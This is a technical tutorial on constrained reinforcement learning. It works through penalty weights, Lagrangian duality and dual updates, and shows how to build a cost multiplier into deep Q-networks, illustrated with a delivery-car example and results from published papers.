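A fixed weight can also enforce a real limit if the agent gives up little reward by avoiding the cost. Suppose the delivery car had a third route with a reward of 9.9 and no close passes. Any weight above 0.025 would make this route better than the short one, and no weight would make the depot more attractive. The designer could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the car's choice. All seven weights worked for Roy and colleagues' agents that only had to look at a marker, for much the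 same reason.

One practical advantage of a fixed penalty over an adjustable one is that it applies in full from the first step. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) suggests that delays in adjusting the penalty weight may explain some of the constraint violations that occur during training with adaptive methods.

A fixed weight may need retuning when the task changes. With a weight of 1.5, the delivery car takes the long route. If roadworks then reduce that route's reward from 6 to 4, the weight above which the car prefers it rises from 4/3 to 2. The car switches to the short route, and the designer has to tune the weight again. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same sensitivity when the budget changes instead of the task. On a simulated drone with several cost limits, agents with a fixed weight tended either to ignore the limit or to give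 up too much reward. An algorithm that varied the weight during training balanced reward and cost better.

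## The Lagrangian: a penalty weight that adjusts itself

A fixed weight needs retuning whenever the rewards, the costs or the budget change. The Lagrangian method keeps the penalised reward r − λc but adjusts λ, raising it while the agent's cost is over the budget and lowering it while the cost is under.

Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian combines them with the budget:

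L(π,λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The term in brackets is the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the budget. The delivery car has a budget of 2. The short route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and the long route has a reward of 6 and a cost of 1. So L is 10 − 2λ if the car always takes the short route, and 6 + λ if it always takes the long one.

Now hold the policy fixed and look for the λ that makes L as small as possible. For the short route, L is −10 at λ = 10 and −1,990 at λ = 1,000, and it keeps falling as λ grows. For the long route, any λ above zero makes L larger, so the minimum is at λ = 0, where L is 6, the reward of the route. The same happens for every policy:

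min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π,λ) = J_r(π) if π is feasible, and −∞ if it is not

Choosing the policy that maximizes this minimum therefore solves the constrained problem, because every infeasible policy scores −∞ and the feasible ones rank by their reward.

The problem is no easier for Q-learning in this form. A policy that slightly exceeds the budget scores −∞, the same as one that exceeds it a hundredfold, so the score doesn't help an agent move towards the budget.

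### Swapping the maximum and the minimum

The Lagrangian method reverses the order. It first finds the best policy for a given λ, and then looks for the λ at which that best value is lowest:

g(λ) = max over π of L(π,λ), then min over λ ≥ 0 of g(λ)

The function g is the dual function. It has one variable per limit, however large the network or the state space. When reward and cost share a discount factor, the Lagrangian is

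L(π,λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λcₜ) ] + λd

For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is the objective of an agent with a fixed penalty, plus a constant. Finding the best policy is therefore an ordinary Markov decision problem with reward r − λc, which Q-learning can solve. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the advantage of the Lagrangian form.

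For the delivery car, g(λ) is the larger of 10 − 2λ and 6 + λ. These are the penalised values 10 − 4λ and 6 − λ with 2λ added to each. The budget enters the calculation through this 2λ term, which changes how g at one λ compares with g at another.

| λ | Short route, 10 − 2λ | Long route, 6 + λ | g(λ) | Cost of the better route minus the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
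| 4/3 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 2 or −1 (tie) |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 | −1 |

The minimum of g is 7.33, at λ = 4/3. A car that always takes the same route can earn at most 6 within the budget, by taking the long route. But a car that takes the short route on one trip in three earns an average of 10/3 + 12/3 = 7.33 per trip, at an average cost of 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. Taking the short route more often would exceed the budget, so this is the best feasible policy, and its reward equals that minimum.

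The minimum of g is never lower than the best feasible reward. The best feasible policy stays within the budget, so its value of L is at least its reward at every λ. Because g(λ) is the highest value of L over all policies, it is an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy, and minimising over λ finds the tightest such bound. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best feasible reward, and it is zero for the delivery car.

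### The dual update

As λ changes, each policy traces a straight line with slope d − J_c(π). The dual function is the upper edge of all these lines, so it is convex, and an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a false minimum. At any λ, the slope of g is the slope for the policy that is best at that λ. (At 4/3, where the routes tie, either of their slopes will do.) A step of size η downhill changes λ by −η(d − J_c), and because λ can't be negative, the algorithm replaces any negative result with zero:

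λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

This is the dual update, and the only information it uses about the agent is the cost the agent incurs. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the car takes the short route and exceeds the budget by 2, so each update raises λ by 0.2. After seven updates λ is 1.4, above the crossing point, and the car switches to the long route. That route is 1 under the budget, so λ falls to 1.3. λ then moves between 1.3 and 1.5. Smaller steps would keep it closer to 4/3.

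Girstl and colleagues apply the update at the end of each episode, using that episode's cost in place of J_c. A single episode's cost can be far from J_c, but if the costs equal J_c on average, the update is what Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call stochastic gradient descent on the dual function.

The update also assumes that the agent has found the best policy for the current λ, which a DQN in training rarely has. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) shows that small departures from this assumption do little harm. If the learned policy's penalised value is within δ of the best, its measured cost still gives the slope of g up to an error of δ. Suppose the car's network undervalues the short route by 0.5. The car then switches routes at λ = 1.17 instead of 1.33, and the updates settle around 1.17. The dual function there is 7.67,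 0.33 above its minimum.

The dual update leaves λ unchanged only when the cost equals the budget exactly, or when λ is already zero and the cost is below the budget. The solution of the constrained problem likewise satisfies λ(J_c − d) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness. This means the penalty weight is zero whenever the best policy leaves some of the budget unused. With a budget of 5, for example, both of the car's routes are feasible. The dual function is then the larger of 10 + λ and 6 + 4λ, and its minimum is 10, at λ = 0. The dual update would therefore bring any positive weight down to zero, and the car would take the short route.

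The update also adjusts λ after the changes that forced a designer to retune a fixed weight. After the roadworks on the long route, a λ near 4/3 is too low, so the car takes the short route and exceeds the budget, and the update raises λ to the new crossing point of 2. When all rewards are ten times larger, λ rises to its new crossing point in the same way, but takes about ten times as many updates with the same step size.

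The update has to be able to lower λ as well as raise it, because too large a λ can lead to a policy that meets the limit but earns less reward than it could. If the delivery car can stay at the depot, any λ above 6 keeps it there, within the budget but with a reward of 0 instead of 7.33. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), which uses the same Lagrangian with a policy-gradient method, states that the penalised solution converges to the constrained one as λ increases, and proposes raising λ slowly until the policy meets the limit. In the delivery example, that convergence fails when λ is above 6.

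### Why the swap loses nothing

For many optimisation problems the duality gap is positive, so minimising over λ gives a value that no feasible solution can reach. The delivery problem would also have a gap if the car had to take the same route every time. Its best feasible reward would be 6, but the minimum of g would still be 7.33. Randomised policies close the gap in every finite CMDP because reward and cost are linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state.

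For a state s and an action a, define the discounted frequency

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The expected total reward is the sum of μ(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Replacing r(s,a) with c(s,a) gives the expected total cost.

Reward and cost are not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose a driver earns 1 for turning left at two junctions in a row, and reaches the second junction only by turning left at the first. Always turning left earns 1 and always turning right earns 0. Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives a driver who turns left with probability 1/2 at each junction and earns 1/4, not 1/2. Averaging their frequencies does give 1/2, because half of the trips reach the second junction and all of those turn left there. The policy with these frequencies turns left with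 probability 1/2 at the first junction and always turns left at the second.

The frequencies must also fit the way the environment moves from state to state. The frequency of being in a state has to equal the frequency of starting there plus the frequency of arriving from elsewhere:

Σ μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) P(s₀ = s) + γ Σ μ(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′)

with the first sum over actions a, and the second over all previous states s′ and actions a′. This is one linear equation for each state. Conversely, any non-negative frequencies that satisfy these equations belong to some policy. It takes action a in state s with probability μ(s,a) divided by the total frequency of s.

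So a finite CMDP is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For the delivery car, with p as the frequency of the short route, the programme is to maximise 6 + 4p subject to 1 + 3p ≤ 2, and the solution is p = 1/3. Every linear programme with a finite best value has a dual programme with the same best value, and λ is the dual variable for the budget constraint. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) use this argument to prove zero duality gap for finite states and actions in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*.

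Paternain and colleagues prove it for continuous states and actions. Their theorem requires that the reward and cost of a single step be bounded, and that some policy have an expected cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). It covers all policies that choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on the current state.

In their proof, they examine how the best feasible reward changes with the budget. The table shows this relationship for the delivery car when it can also stay at the depot.

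| Budget | Best feasible reward | Best policy | Optimal λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | Long route on half of the trips, depot on the others | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | Long route always | Any value from 4/3 to 6 |
| 2 | 7.33 | Short route on one trip in three, otherwise long | 4/3 |
| 3 | 8.67 | Short route on two trips in three, otherwise long | 4/3 |
| 5 | 10 | Short route always | 0 |

An extra unit of budget is worth 6 units of reward while the budget is below 1, 4/3 between 1 and 4, and nothing above 4. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, meaning its slope never increases. Paternain and colleagues show that this always holds. If we average the discounted frequencies of the best policies for two budgets, some policy has those averaged frequencies, and its reward and cost are the averages of the two rewards and costs. So the best reward at the average budget is at least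 the average of the two best rewards. By a standard theorem, concavity and a strictly feasible policy together imply zero duality gap. Without randomisation, the car's best reward would jump from 0 to 6 at a budget of 1 and from 6 to 10 at a budget of 4, so it wouldn't be concave and the proof would fail.

The argument also depends on the expected totals being linear in a single set of frequencies. If reward and cost had different discount factors, each would have its own frequencies. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a result by Feinberg (2000) that checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard when there are many limits, each with a different discount factor, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives another exception.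 The duality gap can be positive when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy has to meet its limit in the worst case. In the paper's example, removing the uncertainty reduces the gap to zero.

Neural networks can't represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the error from restricting the policy to a network. Their bound is proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how far the network may be from the policy it approximates. They tested this on a grid where an agent can cross either of two bridges to reach its goal. One bridge is unsafe but gives a shorter route, and the agent has to avoid it with a probability of 99%. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. When the agent took only one policy-gradient step per update of λ, the gap shrank more slowly. Making the agent treat neighbouring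 cells as one widened the gap, and when the merged blocks were very large, the agent didn't learn to reach the goal.

This bound is of little use for a greedy Q-network, which can't imitate a policy that chooses at random. With two actions, the network's distance from an even random choice is ε = 1, which makes the bound as large as the largest possible total reward. The dual function is not affected, because for any fixed λ some deterministic policy is among the best. A perfectly trained greedy network would therefore still give g(λ) correctly, and λ would still approach 4/3.

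Zero duality gap concerns this value. It doesn't guarantee that the Lagrangian method converges to the optimal policy, although Girstl and colleagues cite it as such a guarantee. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which the optimal λ doesn't lead to an optimal policy.

### How slack in the budget limits λ

The strictly feasible policy in Slater's condition also limits how large the optimal λ can be. Let π̄ be a policy whose expected cost is at least ξ below the budget, and let π* be the best feasible policy. Because the gap is zero, the reward of π* equals g at the optimal weight λ*. That is at least as large as the Lagrangian of π̄:

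J_r(π*) = g(λ*) ≥ L(π̄,λ*) ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ*ξ

Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄)) / ξ

For the delivery car, the long route is 1 below the budget of 2, so λ* is at most (7.33 − 6)/1 = 1.33, which is also its exact value. Staying at the depot leaves more slack but earns less, and gives a weaker bound of 7.33/2 = 3.67. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) shows that with several limits, the same argument bounds the sum of all the multipliers, provided one policy has slack in every limit at once.

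A designer doesn't know the best reward before training, but a rough upper limit on it is enough to bound λ*. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so λ* is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ). With γ = 0.99 and a slack of ξ = 1, that bound is 100. Zaccaria and colleagues double the bound and cap λ at the result. A cap helps a DQN because the network has trouble learning from very large penalties. But the cap is less useful when the slack is small. If the safest known policy is only 0.01 below the budget, the bound rises to 10,000.

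*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls Slater's condition mild, because designers usually know some policy that satisfies the limit with room to spare. A car that can stay at the depot has such a policy, but a car already on a motorway may not. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that strong duality (a gap of zero) always holds in finite problems, even without the condition, and that a strictly feasible policy keeps the optimal multipliers bounded. Suppose the car has only its two routes and a budget of exactly 1. The long route is then feasible with no slack, and the dual function is the larger of 10 − 3λ and 6. Its minimum is 6, which is the long route's return, so the gap is zero, but every λ from 4/3 upwards attains that minimum.

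Zaccaria and colleagues prove that raising the budget by Δ can raise the best reward by at most λ*Δ, where λ* is the optimal λ. Raising the car's budget from 2 to 3 adds 1.33 units of reward, which equals this bound. Raising it from 2 to 5 adds 2.67, less than the bound of 4, because the car has no use for a budget above 4. After training, a designer can read λ as an estimate of how much reward one more unit of budget would add.

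### When no policy is feasible

Suppose the car can't stay at the depot and the budget is 0.5. Even the safest policy, the long route with a cost of 1, is now over the budget. The dual function is the larger of 10 − 3.5λ and 6 − 0.5λ, which falls without end as λ grows, so it has no minimum. Every dual update raises λ, by at least 0.05 when η is 0.1. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that, in general, if every policy exceeds the budget, the gradient for the multiplier is always positive and drives it to infinity.

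If the Q-values were stored in a table, this would do little damage, because the car would take the long route once λ passed 4/3 and further increases wouldn't change its choice. But a Q-network has to predict 6 − λ and 10 − 4λ, and after 20,000 updates λ would be about 1,000. The targets would then be around −1,000 and −4,000 and still falling, so the network would never finish learning them. Roy and colleagues observed this kind of failure in their video-game arena. When the agent wasn't meeting a limit, the multiplier on that limit rose endlessly, the loss of the value network diverged, and the agent's performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers to keep them bounded also kept the loss bounded. A bounded weight prevents the collapse, but the agent still can't meet a budget that no policy can satisfy.

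With a single limit, a designer can check feasibility before using a multiplier. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that this only requires solving an ordinary decision problem with the limited quantity as the objective. For a DQN, the designer trains once on the reward −c. If the resulting policy's cost is below the budget, the problem is feasible, and the difference between the budget and that cost can be used as the slack ξ. If the cost is above the budget, the limit may be impossible to meet, or training may have failed to find the lowest-cost policy.

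The slack also helps to interpret a λ that keeps rising. Suppose no policy can earn more than R_max, and a known policy π̄ is ξ below the budget. Once λ is above (R_max − J_r(π̄))/ξ, every infeasible policy has a lower penalised value than π̄, so the best policy for that λ must be feasible. For the delivery car with a budget of 2, the long route gives a threshold of (10 − 6)/1 = 4. If λ kept rising well past 4, it would be because the network was failing to find the best policy for the penalised reward it was training on, not because of the budget.

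## Building the multiplier into a deep Q-network

The dual update needs only the cost of the agent's episodes. It is harder to keep a Q-network's estimates accurate as λ changes. One design, used in Girstl and colleagues' SafeDQN, trains a single network on the penalised reward r − λc, so all its estimates depend on λ. The other trains separate estimates of future reward and future cost, Q_r and Q_c, and uses λ only to weigh one against the other. *How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022) uses this second design for simulated driving, in an agent also called SafeDQN.

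### A single network for the penalised reward

In outline, the algorithm of Girstl and colleagues runs as follows:

```
start with λ = 0, a network Q, a target copy of Q and an empty buffer
repeat for each episode:
    total = 0
    repeat until the episode stops:
        take the action with the highest Q(s,a),
            or a random action with probability ε
        observe r, c and s′; add c to total; store (s, a, r, c, s′)
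        draw a batch from the buffer; for each transition in it:
            y = r − λc                     if the task ended at s′
            y = r − λc + γ max Q(s′,a′)    otherwise, with the target copy
        take a gradient step on [y − Q(s,a)]²
        from time to time, copy Q into the target copy
    λ = max(0, λ + η(total − d))
```

They set η to 0.001, train on 128 transitions every ten steps, and refresh the target network every 500 steps. λ stays at zero for the first 100,000 steps so that the agent learns the task before any penalty applies. The running total of cost must be reset to zero after every episode, including episodes in those first 100,000 steps. Their pseudocode, however, resets it only after an episode that also updates λ. If someone implemented the pseudocode literally, the first update would use the combined cost of all episodes since the start of training, and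 λ would jump.

An episode can also stop at a time limit, which is 1,000 steps in the mazes. The multiplier λ still changes then, but the target keeps its second term because the task hasn't ended. Without that term, the network would learn that costs stop at the time limit, even though its input doesn't include the time.

The buffer has to store r and c separately. Schmidt and colleagues warn that if it stores penalised rewards instead, old entries become outdated whenever λ changes. Suppose half of the delivery car's stored trips date from λ = 0 and half from λ = 2. The short route's entries would be 10 and 2, and the long route's 6 and 4. The estimates would converge to the averages, 6 and 5, which are the correct values for λ = 1. The car would therefore take the short route, although at λ = 2 the long route is worth 4 and the short route only 2. The car's cost would stay over the budget,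 so the dual update would keep raising λ, and λ would be too high by the time the old entries had left the buffer.

Recomputing r − λc with the current λ whenever a transition is sampled from the buffer solves this problem, but the network's existing estimates are still wrong because they were learned under the old λ. For a fixed policy, the penalised value is Q_r − λQ_c, so raising λ by Δ lowers the value of each state-action pair by Δ times Q_c(s,a), its expected future cost.

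In Girstl and colleagues' mazes, each step has a reward of −0.01 and reaching the goal has a reward of 1. Agents that walk through the marked cells of the smallest maze have a cost of about 18 per episode, 13 over the budget of 5. One such episode raises λ by 0.013. If λ was zero before, the penalised reward for a step in a marked cell falls from −0.01 to −0.023, so all existing estimates for routes through those cells are too high.

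The correction spreads slowly because each target takes the value of the next state from the target copy. Until the next refresh, the new λ affects only the first step of each estimate, and each refresh extends its effect by one step. If the network fitted its targets perfectly, a cost 60 steps ahead would get its new weight only after about 60 refreshes, or 30,000 steps in the environment, while λ changes at the end of every episode. Generalisation between neighbouring positions may shorten the delay, and imperfect fitting will lengthen it.

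*Constraints as Rewards* (2025), which trains robots with a related algorithm, also warns that periodic multiplier updates shift the target Q-values and may destabilise learning. To address this, it estimates the distribution of returns as well as the average.

A large λ also inflates the values. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) keeps them bounded by reweighting reward and cost together, instead of increasing only the cost's weight. Dividing the penalised reward by 1 + λ is a simple way to do this. At λ = 1,000, the car's values become about −4 and −1 instead of −3,990 and −994, and their order stays the same. The network still has to relearn its values when λ changes, unless λ is one of its inputs.

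### Separate estimates of reward and cost

With two estimates, the main changes are in how the agent acts and how it forms its targets:

```
start with λ = 0, networks Q_r and Q_c, a target copy of each,
    and an empty buffer
repeat for each episode:
    total = 0
    repeat until the episode stops:
        take the action with the highest Q_r(s,a) − λQ_c(s,a),
            or a random action with probability ε
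        observe r, c and s′; add c to total; store (s, a, r, c, s′)
        draw a batch from the buffer; for each transition in it:
            a* = the action with the highest Q_r(s′,a′) − λQ_c(s′,a′)
            y_r = r + γ Q_r(s′,a*)    with the target copy
            y_c = c + γ Q_c(s′,a*)    with the target copy
            (y_r = r and y_c = c if the task ended at s′)
        take a gradient step on [y_r − Q_r(s,a)]² + [y_c − Q_c(s,a)]²
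        from time to time, refresh both target copies
    λ = max(0, λ + η(total − d))
```

For the delivery car, Q_r converges to 10 for the short route and 6 for the long one, and Q_c to 4 and 1, whatever λ is. If λ rises from 1 to 2, the combined scores change from 6 and 5 to 2 and 4, and the car takes the long route on its next trip without more training. Roy and colleagues keep a separate estimator for the reward and for each cost in their video-game agents, so that changes in the multipliers don't suddenly change the scale of the values being estimated.

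The advantage is smaller in longer tasks, where Q_r and Q_c also depend on what the agent does after its first action. Those later choices depend on λ, so when λ changes, both estimates go out of date, but only in states from which the agent would now make different later choices.

If λ never changed, the two designs would learn the same thing. Subtracting λ times the cost target from the reward target gives

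y_r − λy_c = r − λc + γ [ Q_r(s′,a*) − λQ_c(s′,a*) ]

Because a* has the highest combined score, the bracket equals the maximum of Q_r − λQ_c over next actions. This is the same as the single network's target if the same copy of the networks both picks a* and supplies the values. Tabular Q-learning would reach the same policy with one estimate or two, so the argument for using two depends on how they respond when λ changes.

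A separate Q_c also lets a designer check the predicted costs, which isn't possible with a single penalised value. Schmidt and colleagues tested whether their driving agent's cost estimate was high just before a crash. Across six traffic scenarios, the estimate flagged between 81% and 96% of the actions that led directly to a crash. Most flagged actions led directly to a crash, except in ordinary motorway driving, where only 21% did. That figure may understate the estimate's accuracy, because a flagged action could also cause a crash several steps later.

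Two formulas in their paper need care in an implementation. The combined score is given as Q + λQ_C, which would favour crashes if both λ and the costs are positive, so the plus sign has to be a minus. Their update for λ also allows it to become negative.

### One next action for both targets

It may seem natural to treat the two estimates as two ordinary Q-learning problems, with the highest next value for reward and the lowest for cost:

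y_r = r + γ max Q_r(s′,a′) and y_c = c + γ min Q_c(s′,a′)

Schmidt and colleagues use these targets by default, and *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) defines its cost estimate with the same minimum. But the maximum and the minimum can come from different actions. Q_r then estimates the reward of an agent that maximizes reward regardless of cost, and Q_c estimates the cost of one that minimizes cost regardless of reward, but the actual agent does neither.

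Suppose the delivery car first chooses between accepting the delivery and running a nearby errand, which has a reward of 5 and no cost. Accepting leads to the junction. Without discounting, separate targets give accepting a reward value of 10, from the short route, and a cost value of 1, from the long one. At λ = 2 the combined score is 10 − 2 = 8, so the car accepts. But no route has both a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. At the junction the car takes the long route, whose penalised value is 4, less than the errand's 5. If both targets follow the long route, accepting has a reward value of 6 and a cost value of 1, so its score is 6 − 2 = 4 and the car runs the errand.

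With correct values at the next state, the error always goes in this direction:

max Q_r(s′,a′) − λ min Q_c(s′,a′) ≥ max [ Q_r(s′,a′) − λQ_c(s′,a′) ]

The two sides are equal only if some action has both the highest reward value and the lowest cost value. Separate targets therefore make states look better than they are exactly where reward and cost conflict. But these targets don't depend on λ, so they don't go out of date when λ changes. The minimum also gives the lowest cost that any policy could achieve from a state, rather than the cost of the policy the agent follows, which helps identify states where the limit can no longer be met.

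Kalweit and colleagues avoid the inconsistency in their motorway agent by basing the cost estimate on the permitted next action with the highest value in the reward network. The agent selects its actions by the same rule, so the estimate describes the agent's own future behaviour.

The choice made less difference in experiments than in the example. Schmidt and colleagues compared their default with a variant that picks one next action by the combined score. They did four training runs of 2 million steps in each scenario. The car earned reward for speed, plus 100 for completing the route. A crash subtracted 100 from the reward and also had a cost of 1.

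| Scenario | Separate targets: return, crash rate | One next action: return, crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 150, 0% | 158, 0% |
| Right turn | 156, 0% | 151, 0% |
| Roundabout | 44, 0% | 97, 0% |
| Motorway driving | 107, 18% | 96, 38% |
| Motorway merge | 5, 0% | 4, 0% |
| Motorway exit | 132, 0% | 88, 1% |

The variant earned more than twice as much reward in the roundabout but less at the motorway exit, where returns varied by more than 50 points between runs. It also crashed more in motorway driving, but Schmidt and colleagues noticed that it oscillated less. The results are probably mixed because reward and cost hardly conflict in these tasks. A crash already reduces the reward by 100 points, so the action with the highest reward value usually has a low cost value too, and the two kinds of target are nearly the same.

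The crash rates are also weak evidence that the limit held. The budget was 0.001 crashes per episode, but each evaluation ran for only 100 episodes. An agent that crashed in 1% of episodes, ten times the budget, would have a 37% chance of finishing all 100 without a crash. The researchers also kept only the policies from the safest tenth of each training run before picking the one with the highest return.

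Updating the multiplier made little difference in these runs. In effect, the agent had a large preset penalty that could rise but hardly fall. The multiplier started at 100 and changed every 2,000 steps, about 1,000 times in all. With a learning rate of 1, an update after crash-free episodes lowered it by 0.001, so it could fall by at most 1 during training.

### Underestimated costs

Choosing by the combined score introduces a bias, because the highest-scoring action is often one whose cost the network has underestimated. Suppose two roads are equally fast and each has a true cost of 1, but each cost estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The car takes the road with the lower estimate. That estimate is 0.5 unless both are 1.5, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.75. The target for the previous state is therefore 0.25 too low on average. If this happens at every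 step, the errors add up through the targets, and with γ = 0.99 the total shortfall approaches 25.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this bias in a Lagrangian version of SAC, the continuous-action algorithm that Liebeskind and colleagues used for heating. They compared its cost estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. On both tasks they show, the estimates were far too low and the agent did poorly at staying within its cost limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes the same weakness in most Lagrangian methods that, like a DQN, learn from old data.

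In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), a similar agent's cost estimate fell to about −800, although the true value could only lie between 0 and 100, and the agent's return collapsed. The paper's remedy is a floor at zero, which in a DQN means replacing any negative cost target with zero. This is easy to add, but it removes only impossible values, so it would not correct an estimate of 0.75 when the true cost is 1. A DQN's bias may be milder, because it chooses from a short list of actions, while an agent with continuous actions can search for the exact point where the estimate is most wrong.

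Selecting a* with the current networks and taking its values from the target copies reduces the bias somewhat. If the current network's cost estimate for an action is low by accident, the older copy's estimate may not be. Double DQN uses the same method against overestimated rewards. However, the copies share most of the current networks' errors, so some bias remains.

Wu and colleagues go further and make the cost estimate deliberately pessimistic. They train several cost networks from different starting weights on the same data, and use the average of their estimates plus k times the standard deviation. If three networks estimate a cost at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, then with k = 2 the agent uses 1.65. This makes actions with uncertain costs less attractive, and the agents in their experiments stayed within the limit more reliably. It also reduces reward, because some policies within the limit now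 appear to exceed it. In their full algorithm, a change to the penalty term makes training steadier, and a k of 0.5 is enough on the tasks they tested.

These errors matter most if the dual update uses the estimate. Wu and colleagues point out that a biased reward estimate does no harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but the update compares the cost with an exact threshold. Suppose training halves every cost estimate for the delivery car, so that the long route appears to cost 0.5 and the short route 2, which exactly meets the budget. If λ started at zero, it would never rise, and the car would keep taking the short route at twice the budget.

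If the update uses measured costs, λ rises until the car changes its behaviour. The scores are 10 − 2λ and 6 − 0.5λ, which cross at λ = 8/3 instead of 4/3, and the higher λ makes up for the low cost estimates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) adjusts λ on the real cost of each training episode for this reason, as does SafeDQN.

Measured costs can't correct errors that differ between actions. If the estimate for the short route fell to 1, equal to the long route's, the car would prefer the short route at every λ. A few more short trips would correct the estimate in this one-decision task, but in a longer task the targets include other estimates that may also be wrong, so the error can last much longer.

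### Discounted estimates and undiscounted budgets

A DQN needs a discount factor below 1 to keep its estimates stable over long episodes, but cost budgets are usually undiscounted totals. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, test agents in simulated navigation and locomotion with a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps. The agents learn their value estimates from discounted costs but are evaluated on undiscounted ones. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its problem with a discounted reward and an undiscounted cost. In SafeDQN, Girstl and colleagues define the limit with discounted costs, but their dual update uses the undiscounted total of each episode.

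At γ = 0.99, a cost 200 steps ahead counts for 13% of its size. Suppose the delivery car receives its reward as soon as it chooses a route. The short route's four close passes come 200 steps later, while the long route's single one comes at once. The cost estimates are then 0.54 and 1, and the combined scores are 10 − 0.54λ and 6 − λ. The short route has the higher score at every λ. λ keeps rising because the measured cost is 4, but a larger λ widens the gap between the scores, so the car never switches.

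*Feasible Actor-Critic* converts a plain total into a discounted threshold by assuming that costs occur evenly over the episode. If the allowed cost per step is k and the episode has N steps, the threshold is

k(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

which is close to k/(1 − γ) for long episodes. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps allows 0.025 per step, so the threshold at γ = 0.99 is 2.5. This works only if the costs really are spread evenly. An agent that incurs no cost for 367 steps and then a cost of 1 on each of the remaining 633 also has a discounted total of about 2.5, and its plain total is 25 times the budget.

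With separate estimates, a designer can give the cost its own discount factor, which a single penalised value doesn't allow. At 0.999, a cost 200 steps ahead still counts for 82%. But errors also accumulate over more steps, and a shortfall of 0.25 per target could grow towards 250, instead of 25 at 0.99. The two designs are also no longer equivalent, because the combined score doesn't correspond to a single penalised reward. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* uses a lower factor, 0.9, for cost in its Lagrangian SAC baseline. A cost 20 steps ahead counts for only 12%, which suits failures that soon follow the mistake that causes them.

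Kalweit and colleagues compute their undiscounted totals over five decisions with a separate output for each number of steps. The first output predicts the cost of the next step alone. The target for the two-step output is the cost just observed plus the one-step prediction at the next state, the target for the three-step output uses the two-step prediction, and so on. No output's target uses that output's own prediction, so the sums stay bounded without discounting. A budget over 1,000 steps would need 1,000 such outputs, and the errors in each would carry over into the next. Schmidt and colleagues also object that a fixed horizon misses violations that come later.

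### Successor features

Two separate networks must each learn how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Girstl and colleagues consider this wasteful, and in SafeDSR they learn that part once. SafeDSR builds on the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. In its simplest form, the successor representation is a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state after taking a given action, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its reward and adding the results gives the reward value. Using costs instead of rewards gives the cost value.

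For larger problems, features replace states. Suppose the delivery car's trips have three features: deliveries made, crowded streets driven and quiet streets driven. The short route has totals of (1, 4, 0) and the long route (1, 1, 7). If a delivery is worth 14 and each street subtracts 1 from the reward for time, the reward weights are (14, −1, −1). Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the same rewards as before, 14 − 4 = 10 and 14 − 8 = 6. If each crowded street involves one close pass, the cost weights are (0, 1, 0) and the costs are 4 and 1. If cyclists then start to use the quiet streets too, the cost weights become (0, 1, 1) and the costs become 4 and 8. The car doesn't have to relearn which streets each route uses.

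In SafeDSR, one network turns a state and action into features φ(s,a), and another predicts their discounted totals M(s,a), the successor features. The reward value is M multiplied by a set of reward weights, and the cost value is M multiplied by a set of cost weights. The feature network and both sets of weights learn from single steps, by predicting r and c and by reconstructing the state and action. M learns as a DQN does, but its target is a list of numbers:

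φ(s,a) + γM(s′,a*)

The current networks choose a* by the combined score, and older copies of these networks supply φ and M. Since there is only one M, the reward and cost values always describe the same policy. λ affects the target only through the choice of a*.

After 50,000 steps, Girstl and colleagues freeze the feature network so that M's inputs stop changing. They assume that reward and cost are weighted sums of the features, and they acknowledge that such features are hard to learn from complex input such as camera images.

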